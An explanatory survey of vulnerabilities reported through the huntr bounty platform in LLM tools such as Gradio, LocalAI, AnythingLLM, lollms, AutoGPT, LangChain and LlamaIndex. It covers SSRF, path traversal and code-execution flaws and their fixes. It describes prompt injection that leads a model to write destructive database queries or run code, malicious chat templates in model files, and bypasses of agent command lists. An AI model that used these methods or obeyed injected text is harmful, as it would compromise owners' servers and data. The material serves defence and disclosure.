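# Security flaws reported through huntr in Gradio, LocalAI, AnythingLLM, lollms and other LLM application tools, 2023 to 2025

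## How huntr works and what its researchers found in LLM tools

Huntr is a bug bounty platform that pays outside researchers who find security flaws in open-source software. From 30 November 2023 it paid only for flaws in artificial intelligence and machine learning projects. Between 2023 and 2025 its researchers reported hundreds of flaws in tools for running large language models (LLMs), chatting with them and using them to build agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as running code or sending email.

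Four of these tools recur in the reports. Gradio is a Python library that developers use to build web pages where other people can try a machine learning model. LocalAI runs models on the owner's hardware and lets other programs call them through an API that mimics OpenAI's. AnythingLLM is a desktop or server chat application that lets users upload documents and ask a model questions about them. Lollms, short for Lord of Large Language Models, is a server for running many models from one place, with a companion web interface called lollms-webui.

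People often run such programs alone, on a laptop, where many of their design choices make sense. A button that opens any file the user names gives no new access there, because the user could open the file anyway. On a shared server, or on a home machine that accepts connections from the internet, strangers can use the same button with the file permissions of whoever started the program. In *SoK*, a survey of vulnerabilities in LLM software, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that many developers assume a secure local setting, while a significant number of users put the software on open networks without adequate access controls. In the revised version, they count 63,243 reachable services.

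### Huntr from 2020 to 2026

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 as huntr.dev, and at first it took reports on all kinds of open-source software. It gained the right to issue CVEs, numbered public records that each describe one software vulnerability. By 2022 it ranked fifth in the world among organisations that issue CVEs, according to Protect AI, a Seattle company that sells security products for machine learning systems. Protect AI announced its purchase of huntr on 8 August 2023.

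The new owner moved the site to huntr.com. Huntr told users that it would honour bounties on existing reports only if they were validated by 30 November 2023, and that it would then pay only for flaws in the AI and machine learning projects on its list. It multiplied some rewards by up to ten for flaws that let an attacker read or write a model or its training data. Ordinary software flaws still earned bounties if they affected an AI system, and most of the flaws researchers went on to find were of this kind.

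Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, later bought Protect AI and huntr with it; huntr dates its own acquisition to July 2025. Under its new owner, huntr ended its bounty program for open-source software, closing it to new reports on 30 June 2026 and locking it on 31 July. It replaced the program with a series of contests in which entrants try to make a sandboxed AI agent break its rules. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* scheduled the series to open on 12 June 2026. A separate program for flaws in model file formats stayed open.

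Huntr said it made the change partly to relieve maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, because checking reports had become a heavy burden. The Apache Software Foundation had stopped accepting reports through huntr, citing their volume and poor quality. Reports that nobody had processed by 31 July stay private, so some real flaws may never get a public record through huntr. One vulnerability database still listed about 40 CVE records credited to huntr in the 180 days to November 2026, but that period began in May and includes the program's last weeks.

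### From submission to publication

Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, as of September 2025, set out four steps. First, a researcher files a report through a private form and demonstrates that the flaw can be exploited. Huntr then asks the project's maintainer to confirm or reject the report. If the maintainer confirms it, the researcher earns a bounty and huntr assigns a CVE where one applies; if the maintainer does not respond, huntr's staff decide within a 45-day window. Next, the maintainer usually writes a fix and shows huntr the exact code change, and whoever supplied the fix also earns a bounty. Finally, huntr automatically publishes the report and its CVE 90 days after the report was created, unless the maintainer makes a reasonable request for more time.

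The deadline was not always 90 days. When huntr announced its move to huntr.com in 2023, it said it hoped to be able to disclose vulnerabilities publicly when maintainers did not respond. By March 2024, Protect AI gave maintainers at least 45 days' notice before publishing each of its own roundups of huntr findings.

For example, a researcher with the username ranjit-git reported in that period that AnythingLLM could be used to steal configuration data from Amazon's cloud. Huntr rated the flaw critical, which corresponds to 9.0 or more on the ten-point CVSS severity scale, and paid $1,500. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0455* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that huntr reserved the CVE number on 12 January 2024 and published the record 44 days later, on 25 February, with a link to the code change that fixed the flaw.

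Huntr issues CVEs itself and promised only that either a maintainer or a huntr staff member had approved each one, so a CVE from huntr does not prove that the maintainer agreed. If a maintainer did not want a CVE, huntr usually did not issue one, but it reserved the right to do so when a flaw put many users at serious risk.

Most reports earned no bounty. In mid-2025, huntr listed 73 reports for Gradio, 19 of which had earned bounties, from $125 for a medium-severity flaw to $1,500 for a critical one. Huntr or the maintainers had closed most of the others as duplicates, "not applicable", spam, or "informative", a label for observations that did not merit a reward. A few were still pending.

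### Five kinds of flaw

Five terms cover much of what researchers reported.

Remote code execution (RCE) lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine over a network. For example, if a web calculator passes whatever visitors type to the Python interpreter, it will solve a sum, but it will also run any other code they enter, such as an instruction to print the server's time. Attackers want RCE more than any other outcome because it gives them access to everything the program can access. Several different mistakes can lead to it.

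Path traversal is a flaw in how a program handles file names. For example, a program might store pictures in one folder and locate each file by adding a user-supplied name to the folder's name. Operating systems have a notation for "go up one folder", so if the program accepts a name containing it, the user can reach files in other folders. The reliable fix is to resolve any such notation to get the file's final location, then refuse any location outside the permitted folder. Filters that search the name for forbidden characters tend to miss other ways of writing them.

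In huntr's reports, local file inclusion (LFI) means that a server reads or returns a file from its own disk that it should not expose. A page meant to display a user's attachment might accept any file path and return one of the server owner's private files. Attackers can use path traversal to exploit this flaw, but they don't need it if the program accepts full file paths.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an attacker make a server send requests of the attacker's choosing. Many chat tools fetch a web page when a user pastes its address. Suppose an outside attacker pastes the address of an office printer that only machines inside the building can reach. If the server is inside the building, it fetches the printer's status page and returns it to the attacker. If the address belongs to a cloud provider's internal service instead, the response may contain credentials. A fix has to check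 where an address leads, including after a redirect, before the server connects.

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a script on a web page makes the visitor's browser send a command to another program, such as a chat program running on the visitor's computer. The program will carry out the command if it does not check which site the command came from. A program can therefore be open to attack even if it accepts connections only from its own machine. An attacker could exploit one path traversal in lollms-webui this way, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-1511* (2024), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. The usual defences are to check a request's origin or to require a secret token that other sites cannot read.

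### Lunary and missing access control

Lunary is a platform on which companies monitor their LLM applications and store prompts, the texts those applications send to a model. Many organisations can share one Lunary server, so for every request the server has to check that the sender has logged in and that whatever the sender wants to change belongs to the sender's organisation. In a long series of reports, researchers found places where Lunary's code checked only the login, so a logged-in user could change another organisation's data without needing an odd file name or forged address.

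In CVE-2024-5389, for example, a request to change a prompt in a dataset included the prompt's ID number and a project ID. Wang and colleagues describe how a logged-in user who altered or left out the project ID could create, edit or delete prompts in other organisations' datasets, overwriting their work and tampering with their experiments. Huntr published the report in June 2024 and paid $900 for it. In September it published CVE-2024-7473, a different researcher's report of a way to update any prompt.

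Ileana Barrionuevo, a security engineer and teacher in Córdoba, Argentina, found the first flaw. Huntr's *Spotlight on acciobugs*, a profile titled with her username, explains a related mistake she found in the same program. When a user with team-management rights assigned a colleague to a project, the server copied the project's identifier from the request into the table that links accounts to projects, without checking that the project belonged to the user's organisation. Such a user could add members of other organisations to a project, or gain administrator rights in projects that were not theirs. To fix this, the server must check on every request that the record belongs to the requester's organisation. Barrionuevo said she was surprised to find such basic bugs in projects that big companies use.

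Lunary also failed to revoke access for users whom an organisation had removed. In CVE-2024-1741, they could still use an old login token to read, edit and delete the organisation's prompt templates. That report earned $1,800, the largest bounty on huntr's Lunary list.

### How many flaws, and where

The survey by Wang and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and 360 AI Security Lab gives the best measure of scale. They began with popular LLM projects on GitHub and collected vulnerability records from seven sources, including all 1,497 reports that huntr had made public by 5 October 2024. They kept records from 2023 and 2024 that concerned LLM software and removed duplicates, which left 597. Two of the researchers labelled these by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The two labellers agreed moderately well on an early sample (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is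 perfect agreement) and reached 0.91 on a second sample after clarifying their guidelines. The final set holds 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects.

Huntr supplied 348 of the 529, about two thirds. That share depends a little on how the researchers handled duplicates. One flaw often appears in several databases, and the 894 duplicates they removed all came from sources other than huntr.

The revised paper classes 81.5% of the flaws as ordinary software flaws, of the sort web applications had long before language models, and 18.5% as specific to LLMs. The LLM-specific flaws include trusting a model's output too far, which an attacker can exploit through prompt injection, text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Path traversal makes up 22.9% of the total, or about 121 cases, compared with 23 for SSRF and 15 for CSRF. RCE is not in this ranking because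 the survey sorts flaws by cause, and RCE is a consequence.

The SSRF figure is probably an undercount. Huntr's guidelines class "blind or otherwise limited" SSRF as informational, and many SSRF reports on the AnythingLLM list were marked as duplicates or informative and did not get their own CVE.

The first version of the paper also counts flaws by project:

| Project | Type of tool | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
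| AnythingLLM | Chat with documents | 49 |
| Lunary | Monitoring and prompt storage | 44 |
| ChuanhuChatGPT | Web chat interface | 22 |
| Gradio | Web pages for models | 13 |
| lollms | Model server | 12 |
| LocalAI | Model server | 10 |

These numbers cover all seven sources, so they are not counts of huntr reports. They are also a poor way to rank the projects by security, because researchers look hardest at projects that have a bounty and code they can easily run on their own computers.

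The survey's figure of 12 flaws for lollms is far too low for the two lollms programs together. Its table lists the lollms repository but has no row for lollms-webui, although the text discusses flaws in lollms-webui. Python projects with ten or fewer flaws share a single row, so the lollms-webui flaws are either counted there or included in the 12. Radical Notion's *parisneo lollms-webui Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects public records, lists 58 CVEs since 2024 for lollms-webui alone, though some of them postdate the survey's cutoff in October 2024.

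## Gradio, LocalAI and AnythingLLM: servers that fetched addresses and opened files they should have refused

Gradio, LocalAI and AnythingLLM all fetch content for their users. A Gradio page can load a picture from a web address, LocalAI downloads models, and AnythingLLM reads web pages so a model can answer questions about them. In many of the flaws that huntr's researchers found, the server used its own access to the network and the disk to fetch any address or open any file the user named.

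### Gradio's unchecked downloads

When a visitor to a Gradio page submits a file, the browser can send a web address instead of the file. The function `save_url_to_cache` then downloads and stores whatever is at that address. In Gradio 4.21.0 it did so without adequate checks, according to GCVE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in gradio-app/gradio* (2024), the public record of CVE-2024-4325. A visitor could therefore make the server request data from another machine on its local network or from a cloud provider's metadata service.

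A metadata service gives a rented server information about itself, sometimes including temporary credentials for the owner's other cloud services, and only that server can request it. Amazon's newer version also requires a token that a simple page fetch cannot obtain, so the damage depended partly on how the owner had set up the machine.

The flaw scored 8.6. An attacker needed no login and no help from a legitimate user, and could read confidential data but not alter it. The researcher who reported it earned $750, according to *gradio-app / gradio*, huntr's list of Gradio reports.

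Refusing any submitted address that looks internal does not fix a flaw like this. An attacker can point a domain name they own at an internal address, so the server has to look up the name and check the numeric address it gets. A public page can also redirect to an internal address, so the server has to repeat the check at each redirect or refuse to follow it. Finally, the attacker can change where the name points between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. To prevent this, the server must connect to the same numeric address that it checked.

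Gradio's developers eventually wrote a small library for this job, safehttpx, after an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. The library looks up each name through Google's public DNS service and guards against DNS rebinding, according to the developers' description in Ecosyste.ms' *safehttpx*. It also lets a developer exempt particular domains, because some organisations run their own DNS that makes public sites appear to have internal addresses.

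### Four answers to one question

Anyone running Gradio in 2024 needed to know which version was safe from CVE-2024-4325. The public records disagree:

| Who set the range | Affected Gradio versions |
|---|---|
| huntr | all, up to "latest" |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | up to 4.21.0 |
| GitHub and GitLab | up to 4.36.0 |
| US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | all before 4.41.0 |

Huntr's "latest" presumably meant the latest version when the researcher filed the report, but a scanner that applies the word literally will also flag every later release. CISA's figure matches the version in the report. GitHub's advisory, which OSV republishes as *GHSA-973g-55hp-3frw* (2024), lists 4.36.0 as the last affected version and lists no fixed version. That was probably the newest release when GitHub reviewed the advisory on 6 June 2024. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2024-4325* (2024) still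 listed no available solution.

The NVD's cut-off looks too early. The release notes for 4.41.0, which the security company Safety reproduces in *Gradio*, do not mention an SSRF fix. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-48052* (2024), the same function still placed no restrictions on addresses in 4.42.0, where an attacker could reach it through Gradio's download button. *CVE-2024-47167* (2024), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes SSRF through the same part of the server again in October 2024.

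The notes for the first test version of Gradio 5 list a DNS lookup as part of the address check. Gradio 5 came out on 9 October 2024, and Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) confirmed that the developers had dealt with the SSRF the auditors found. A cautious owner would therefore treat version 5, not 4.41.0, as the first fixed release. However, a Protect AI roundup of 20 flaws included an SSRF in `save_url_to_cache` and marked all 20 as fixed.

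Gradio has had at least one SSRF flaw since. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-66* (2026) describes how an application that loaded somebody else's Gradio app added an address from that app's configuration to its own list of permitted destinations. An attacker could publish a malicious app and wait for others to load it. Version 6.6.0 fixed the flaw in February 2026.

### Attempts and break-ins

CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2024-4325, but it made that assessment on 6 June 2024, less than two hours after huntr published the CVE. Later evidence comes mainly from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs honeypots, decoy servers made to look vulnerable so that they attract attacks. According to GCVE, these honeypots first logged attempts to exploit the flaw on 25 September 2024 and most recently on 2 November 2026. The traffic was light by then, with two connections on the last day and a weekly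 average that rounds to zero.

Honeypot records are good evidence that somebody is looking for vulnerable Gradio servers, but honeypots are decoys, so the records cannot show that an attacker has broken into a real server. The claim of a successful break-in rests on one entry in a second feed, KEVIntel, which labelled the flaw "Successful Exploitation" in October 2025. The entry cites an unspecified public report and names no victim. GCVE marks the flaw as exploited on the basis of either feed, with 70% confidence in each.

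### Files that Gradio gave away

Huntr's Gradio list includes five paid reports of ways to read files that the server should have kept private. In one, CVE-2024-4941, the fault was in the component that displays JSON, a common text format for structured data. Gradio components often need to show files that a developer's code has output. Gradio therefore searches the output for anything labelled as a file path and copies that file into a temporary folder that visitors can download from. The JSON component ran this search on text supplied by a visitor, so a visitor could submit the labelled path of any file on the server and download the copy.

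The attacker needed no login, and OSV's *CVE-2024-4941* gives a score of 7.5. A sound fix must distinguish paths that the developer's code produced from paths in a visitor's text. Gradio's notes for the version 5 test release mention "postprocess hardening", which concerns the stage where this mistake occurred, but do not link it to this CVE.

A 2023 report, CVE-2023-6572, described a way to compromise Gradio's own source code through GitHub Actions, the service that runs the project's automated tests and builds. Huntr rated it critical and paid $1,500. Such jobs often hold passwords for publishing new releases. If a job runs code from a stranger's proposed change while it holds those passwords, the stranger may be able to steal them or alter the project, putting everyone who installs the next release at risk. In 2024 researchers reported several more ways to extract secrets from Gradio's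 automated jobs. Huntr paid $750 for one and marked two others as informative, but gave all three a CVE.

### ChuanhuChatGPT and an old copy of Gradio

ChuanhuChatGPT, a web chat interface built on Gradio, relied on Gradio to restrict visitors to files in a folder of web assets. But it shipped with an old version of Gradio that had a known path traversal, so visitors without authorisation could read other files, including `config.json`, which holds the program's API keys. An API key lets its holder use a paid model service at the owner's expense. ChuanhuChatGPT's flaw, CVE-2024-3234, scored 9.8, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3234* (2024) lists 20240305 as the fixed version.

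Gradio had already fixed the underlying mistake in version 4.11.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-51449* (2023), published on 22 December 2023. ChuanhuChatGPT's fixed version is dated more than ten weeks later. A Python project normally specifies which versions of a library to install, so its users may not get a fix to the library until the maintainer updates that requirement.

The same mistake scored only 5.6 in Gradio, where an attacker had to know the path of the file they wanted. That path is hard to guess when every developer builds a different application. ChuanhuChatGPT is a single published program whose settings file has the same name in every installation, which probably explains much of the difference.

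### LocalAI: models, backends and keys

A user can install a model in LocalAI by sending the server the address of a file that describes the model. The API endpoint for this, `/models/apply`, also accepted addresses on the internal network, which made it open to SSRF, and addresses of files on the server's disk. If a file on the disk did not describe a model, the server's error message included part of the file's text. Because the message was short, the report calls this a *partial* LFI. Anyone who could connect to the API could exploit the flaw. Protect AI scored it 5.8 and advised users to upgrade to version 2.17.

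CVE-2024-6983 was more serious. LocalAI runs models through separate programs called backends. The owner's configuration should decide which backend runs, but LocalAI 2.17.1 also took instructions from other inputs. An attacker could upload a compiled program and have LocalAI run it as a backend. According to GCVE's *Remote Code Execution in mudler/localai* (2024), the flaw scored 8.8 for severity, the attacker needed a low level of access, and version 2.19.4 fixed it. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes the upload as a malicious configuration file. Both descriptions may be right, since a configuration file can name the program to run.

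The records differ here as well. Huntr lists every version before 2.19.4 as affected, but the NVD lists only 2.17.1, so a scanner that relies on the NVD would miss the releases in between.

An owner can require an API key for every request to LocalAI, but a third flaw, CVE-2024-7010, could reveal the key. A simple text comparison stops at the first character that differs, so a guess with the right first character takes very slightly longer to reject than one with the wrong one. By timing the responses, an attacker can find the first character, then the second, and so on.

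For a key of *n* characters, each with *k* possible values, this cuts the maximum number of guesses from *k*ⁿ to *k* × *n*. For a key of 32 letters and digits, the maximum falls from more than 10⁵⁷ to 1,984. In practice the attacker has to repeat each guess many times, because network delays vary far more than the comparison time does. The attack works best from nearby. The flaw scored 7.5, and The Hacker News advised users to install the latest version. The usual fix is a comparison that takes the same time whether or not the characters match.

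Researchers reported timing flaws in the other two programs too, in Gradio's password check and AnythingLLM's login token. Huntr rated the Gradio flaw medium severity and paid $125 for it, and rated the AnythingLLM flaw high and paid $750.

### AnythingLLM: links

CVE-2024-0455, which ranjit-git reported, was a flaw in how AnythingLLM handled submitted links. An attacker could submit a link that led to Amazon's metadata service, and the document AnythingLLM made from the page would contain the server's cloud credentials. The attacker needed a manager or administrator account, unless the program was running in single-user mode, and had to know or guess that the server ran on Amazon's cloud. The attack failed if the owner had blocked the metadata service with a firewall. Version 1.0.0 fixed the flaw, according to GCVE's *SSRF on AWS deployed instances of AnythingLLM via /metadata* (2024).

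Huntr scored this flaw 9.9 and the NVD scored it 7.5. Huntr assumed an attacker with stolen credentials could also change or shut down the server, while the NVD counted only the theft of data. The NVD also assumed the attacker needed no account, which contradicts the description in the same record. Neither score predicts how often attackers will try the flaw. EPSS is a statistical model that estimates the chance a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. Its estimate for this flaw was 0.8% in November 2026. For the Gradio SSRF, which huntr scored lower, the estimate was 37%.

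Protect AI described how a link submitted through the same feature could open files on the server's disk, including settings that contained secrets. In CVE-2024-3149, a submitted link could also reach the collector, an internal component that processes documents for AnythingLLM.

Researchers then repeatedly reported ways around the repaired address check. huntr's list for AnythingLLM, *mintplex-labs / anything-llm*, includes bypasses that used a redirect, an internal address written in unusual Unicode characters, or a domain name that points inside the network. One report, titled "AnythingLLM still has SSRF vulnerability", earned $450 and received the identifier CVE-2024-4084. Researchers were still reporting a bypass by redirect in August 2024.

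### AnythingLLM: managers who could create administrators

An AnythingLLM manager ranks above an ordinary user and below an administrator. The web interface hid certain settings from managers, but the server did not enforce the limit, so a manager could still change them by sending the request directly, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-0439*. In CVE-2024-0795, a manager could also create an account with the administrator role and then log in with it. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0795* (2024) gives this flaw a score of 7.2 and lists version 1.0.0 as the fix.

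Two more flaws with the same result followed within three months, each also scoring 7.2. In April 2024, OSV's *CVE-2024-3283* (2024) described a preferences page where the server accepted any setting a manager sent, including the one that controls multi-user mode. A manager could change that setting and then use the multi-user set-up step, which creates an administrator.

The third route, in May, used workspaces, where AnythingLLM users keep documents and chats. The server passed managers' workspace edits to the database without filtering them, so a manager could hide an instruction to create an administrator inside an ordinary edit, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-4287* (2024). Protect AI advised validating the data and restricting such nested instructions. Protect AI's *Manager Role Exploitation for Administrator Account Creation* (2024) lists the patched version as "0.0.0", so owners can't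 use that entry to find out which version to install.

Fixing one page at a time left others vulnerable. A more durable design accepts only a fixed list of fields from each page and checks the user's role wherever the code can create an administrator.

### AnythingLLM: a setting that became code

The largest bounty on the AnythingLLM list, $1,620, went to the researcher who reported CVE-2024-3104. AnythingLLM can use LocalAI to run its models, and one of its settings holds the LocalAI server's address. AnythingLLM saved that address in an environment file, a plain text file of names and values that the program reads when it starts. Because it did not check the address properly, an attacker who could change the setting could write extra text into the file. Some environment variables affect how a program starts and what code it loads. Protect AI describes how the attacker could then use a series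 of further requests to make the server run code they had planted.

The flaw scored 9.6. Protect AI's table marks it as fixed and cites a code change instead of a release number. For a setting like this, the program should accept only a valid web address and reject line breaks, which would let one value add new entries.

### AnythingLLM: getting past normalizePath()

AnythingLLM also had several path traversal flaws. In early 2024 a manager could download any file on the server through the feature that loads profile pictures (CVE-2024-0550), and a later report described reading and deleting files through the company logo (CVE-2024-3025). The program's defence was `normalizePath()`, a function that cleans up a file name before the server uses it.

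The researcher who reported CVE-2024-5211 found a file name that still pointed to the wrong location after AnythingLLM had cleaned it. A user with the manager role could use it to read, delete or overwrite files in AnythingLLM's storage folder, which holds the user database and the program's configuration. An attacker could therefore take over an administrator's account or break the installation. The flaw scored 9.1 for severity and earned a $1,260 bounty, and Protect AI advised upgrading to the latest version.

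Two months later another researcher reported a way to bypass `normalizePath()` on Windows, where file paths follow different rules. Huntr lists that report as high severity but "informative", with no bounty and no CVE. Huntr also lists two Windows reports for Gradio. One, a path traversal, was also marked "informative". The other, a flaw in how Gradio blocks listed folders (CVE-2024-12217), earned a $125 bounty.

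## lollms and agent-building tools: how settings, model files and model output became running code

Lollms can install extensions, load models published by strangers, and run code on the server. Agent-building tools go further by letting a language model choose which commands or database queries to run. In the most severe flaws researchers reported in these programs, text from an untrusted source ran as code.

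### lollms: settings that switched off the safeguards

Lollms-webui has an endpoint, `/execute_code`, that runs code on the server. The owner's settings control whether the endpoint works and whether the program validates the code first. Another safeguard blocks some functions altogether when the server accepts connections from other machines.

In CVE-2024-4326, an attacker could remove these safeguards over the network because the `/apply_settings` endpoint had too little protection. The attacker would turn on code execution, turn off validation and set the server's host to localhost, the name a computer uses for itself. According to GCVE (2024), the attack exploited a delay before the program enforced new settings. The program evidently treated the server as private while it was still accepting outside connections.

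The flaw scored 9.8 for severity, and version 9.5 fixed it. A more secure design keeps security settings where they can't be changed over the network, for example in a file that only the owner can edit.

Other settings were dangerous because they held file paths. Lollms-webui did not properly check the paths to the chat database and to the program that produces PDF documents, so an attacker could use them to run code, according to GCVE's *CWE-29*, a list of path traversal flaws. The vulnerability, CVE-2024-2360, also scored 9.8.

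### lollms: a chat template that could run commands

A language model takes one continuous text as input, so a chat program has to combine the user's messages, the model's replies and any instructions into a single text. A chat template specifies how to combine them. Publishers often store the template inside the model file because different models need different layouts.

Llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, filled in these templates with Jinja2, a template language that can also evaluate expressions and call functions. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode for templates from untrusted authors, but the library used the ordinary mode, as INCIBE's *CVE-2024-34359* describes. A malicious publisher could therefore put in a template commands that would run on a victim's machine when the victim loaded the model and began to chat.

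The flaw affected llama-cpp-python versions from 0.2.30 up to, but not including, 0.2.72, according to *CVE-2024-34359 llama-cpp-python*, an entry in the security company Fluid Attacks' database. Lollms-webui still used 0.2.61, so it lacked the library's fix, as ChuanhuChatGPT did with its old copy of Gradio. GCVE (2024) lists the resulting flaw in lollms-webui separately, as CVE-2024-4897.

Two sources describe the same attack on CVE-2024-4897 differently. A Protect AI roundup of 32 vulnerabilities describes a malicious third-party model that exploits an old version of llama-cpp-python. Wang and colleagues describe a chat template from a remote source that lollms-webui renders with Jinja2. The template is the part of the model file that carries the commands.

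The roundup also links to the wrong huntr report. GitLab's advisory shows that the linked report concerns CVE-2024-4078, a path traversal flaw in the function that uninstalls a binding, a component that connects lollms to a model library. The flaw allowed an attacker to make the server run their Python file.

LiteLLM, a gateway for calling many models through one interface, had a similar template flaw. Its `hf_chat_template` method passed user input to Jinja2 without sanitizing it, according to Protect AI's *April 2024 Vulnerability Report* (2024). Wang and colleagues conclude that programs should treat a model from a remote source as untrusted input.

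### lollms: a path filter and its bypasses

A lollms extension is a folder containing a Python file, which the server runs when it loads the extension. This makes path traversal especially dangerous, because an attacker who can upload a file and choose the folder from which lollms loads an extension can run any code.

Version 9.4 had already fixed CVE-2024-2624, a path traversal that let attackers overwrite configuration files. On 16 May 2024 huntr published CVE-2024-3435, which let an attacker send altered settings through the `save_settings` endpoint. GCVE (2024) describes it as a way around existing patches that could lead to RCE. It scored 8.4, and version 9.5 fixed it. A related flaw published the same day let an attacker add a path to the extensions list in the settings, making lollms-webui load a malicious file from another folder.

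The next bypasses involved Windows, which accepts a backslash as well as a forward slash between folder names. Lollms checked paths with two functions, `sanitize_path` and `sanitize_path_from_endpoint`. Attackers could bypass both on Windows in versions before 9.5.0, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-3429* (2024), published on 6 June.

NVD's *CVE-2024-4315 Detail* reports that `sanitize_path_from_endpoint` still failed to handle backslashes, the Windows path separator, in version 9.5. The function checked for suspicious patterns and absolute paths, which start from the top of the disk. An attacker could read or delete any file on the system, according to Protect AI's *Windows Path Traversal* (2024), which became public on 12 June. The flaw scored 9.1, and version 9.8 fixed it.

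Owners who followed these fixes by version number could easily make mistakes. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-4881* (2024), about another backslash flaw, lists version 9.4.0 as affected but 5.9.0 as fixed.

The last bypass in the sequence began with CVE-2024-4320, which huntr published on 6 June with a score of 9.8. The `/install_extension` endpoint passed a user-supplied name to `build_extension()`, which ran a Python file from whatever folder the name led to. The maintainer patched that endpoint, but another one led to the same function.

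In *Critical Path Traversal Flaw Leads to Remote Code Execution in parisneo/lollms*, Nhien Pham explains how that second endpoint, `/mount_extension`, got past the filter. By then most endpoints passed paths through `sanitize_path()`, which rejected repeated dots, repeated slashes and absolute paths. This endpoint checked a category and a folder name separately, then joined them with a slash. An empty category and a folder name with no forbidden patterns both passed the check, but the joined text began with the slash, which made it an absolute path. Python discards the base folder when joining it to an absolute path, so the result could lead outside the permitted location.

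The attacker still had to upload files and know where lollms stored them. The maintainer acknowledged the report promptly and removed the dangerous functions.

The flaw Pham found has its own number, CVE-2024-5443, but Protect AI's *Path Traversal Leading to Remote Code Execution in Extension Mounting Function* (2024), public from 22 June, lists it under CVE-2024-4320. An owner who had already dealt with CVE-2024-4320 might think nothing was left to do, when they still needed version 9.8.

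### Checking where a path leads

`sanitize_path()` examined the text that the user sent, but the operating system acts on the final path, after the program has decoded that text, joined it to other text and interpreted it by the rules of the system it runs on. If the filter's author fails to anticipate even one form of input that could become a dangerous path during these steps, an attacker can use it. AnythingLLM's `normalizePath()` failed in a similar way.

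The stronger check, and the usual one for path traversal, tests only whether the final location is inside the permitted folder. To find that location, the program must decode the input, join it to the folder and follow any symbolic links, which are files that point to other places on the disk. This check would have caught both the backslashes and the empty category, because both led outside the folder, and the developer would not have had to anticipate either trick.

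A check that a path is inside the permitted folder has to compare whole folder names, because a plain text comparison would treat `/data/models-private` as being inside `/data/models`. The program must finish decoding the path before the check. It also has to protect the setting that defines the permitted folder and stop users from uploading files into a folder from which it loads code.

The code that Pham published shows that the lollms function for loading extensions resolved the path to its final location. It then ran the file at that location without checking whether it was inside the extensions folder.

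A check at that point would have protected every endpoint that used the function. An attacker could reach the function by installing, mounting or reinstalling an extension. The reinstallation flaw, CVE-2024-2356, scored 9.6. Huntr reserved its CVE number in March 2024 but did not publish the record until February 2026.

The same kind of mistake returned in a later release, lollms 2.1.0. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10595* (2026) described how the software joined a visitor's path to a folder without checking where it led. Starlette, the web framework lollms uses, normally removes the notation for "go up one folder", but an encoded form got through. Without logging in, an attacker could read any file the server could read. Version 3 fixed the flaw.

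### AutoGPT: a web page that gives orders

AutoGPT gives a language model a goal and lets it plan and carry out the steps, which can include running shell commands on the operating system. Protect AI's roundup of 32 vulnerabilities lists CVE-2024-1879, a CSRF flaw in AutoGPT that led to RCE. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8, and version 5.1 fixed it.

In many web applications, CSRF lets an attacker change a setting or post a message. If the application is an agent that can run commands, a malicious web page can use CSRF to make it run one.

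An AutoGPT owner can limit the agent with a list of permitted or forbidden shell commands. CVE-2024-1881, which also scored 8.8, made it possible to bypass these lists.

Lists like this are hard to enforce because one line of shell text can contain several commands, and a program that checks only the first word also lets through any commands after it. A safer program starts one permitted command directly, without a shell, and passes it the remaining text as data. The owner still has to leave out any command that can start other programs, such as the Python interpreter, which would let the agent run almost anything.

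### LlamaIndex and LiteLLM: text passed to eval

Python's built-in function `eval` runs a piece of text as a Python expression. Developers sometimes use it as a quick way to turn text such as "[1, 2, 3]" back into a list. This works on ordinary data, but `eval` will also run an expression that deletes files.

LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to an organisation's own data, used `eval` in a class called `RunGptLLM`. Protect AI lists the flaw as CVE-2024-4181, with a score of 8.8 and a fix in version 0.10.13. The class connects to a model running on another server, so the text passed to `eval` presumably came from that server's replies. If so, whoever controlled the server could run code on the machine of anyone who used it, even if the model wrote nothing malicious.

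LiteLLM had this flaw in `get_secret()`, which looks up values such as API keys in environment variables. According to Protect AI, an attacker could change those variables through the `/config/update` endpoint, and the function would then pass the attacker's text to `eval`. A gateway like LiteLLM is a valuable target because it usually holds its owner's keys for several model services.

Neither program needed `eval` to read data, because a JSON parser or Python's `ast.literal_eval` can read values such as numbers, text and lists without running function calls.

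### When the model writes the dangerous text

In LiteLLM's `get_secret()` flaw, an attacker sent malicious text straight to the program, so the attack did not depend on a language model. In other flaws, the attacker writes to the model in ordinary language, the model produces code or a query, and the program runs it.

LangChain, a library for building applications out of calls to language models, had such a flaw, CVE-2024-8309, in a component called `GraphCypherQAChain`. A user asks a question in plain English, such as which supplier makes a part, and a model translates it into Cypher, the query language of the Neo4j database. LangChain then runs the query and uses the result to answer. A user could use prompt injection to make the model write a query that read, changed or deleted confidential records.

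Wang and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field. The standard defence is for the developer to write the query in advance and pass the user's text separately, as data. Developers cannot do this when the model writes the whole query. The most dependable protection is to restrict what the database account can do. If LangChain logs in with an account that can only read the supplier table, a malicious query cannot delete anything or read the payroll.

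LlamaIndex's `PandasQueryEngine` answers questions about tables by having a model write Python code. It ran that code with `exec`, which is like `eval` but accepts whole programs, so an attacker could use prompt injection to run commands on the server. This flaw, CVE-2023-39662, was reported in a GitHub issue.

The maintainers' patch rejected code that contained certain patterns, including underscores in variable names. Many of Python's internal features have underscores in their names, and attackers often exploit these features to escape restrictions. But researchers found a way to run commands without underscores, and the bypass was assigned CVE-2024-3271. The patch failed for much the same reason as lollms's path filter.

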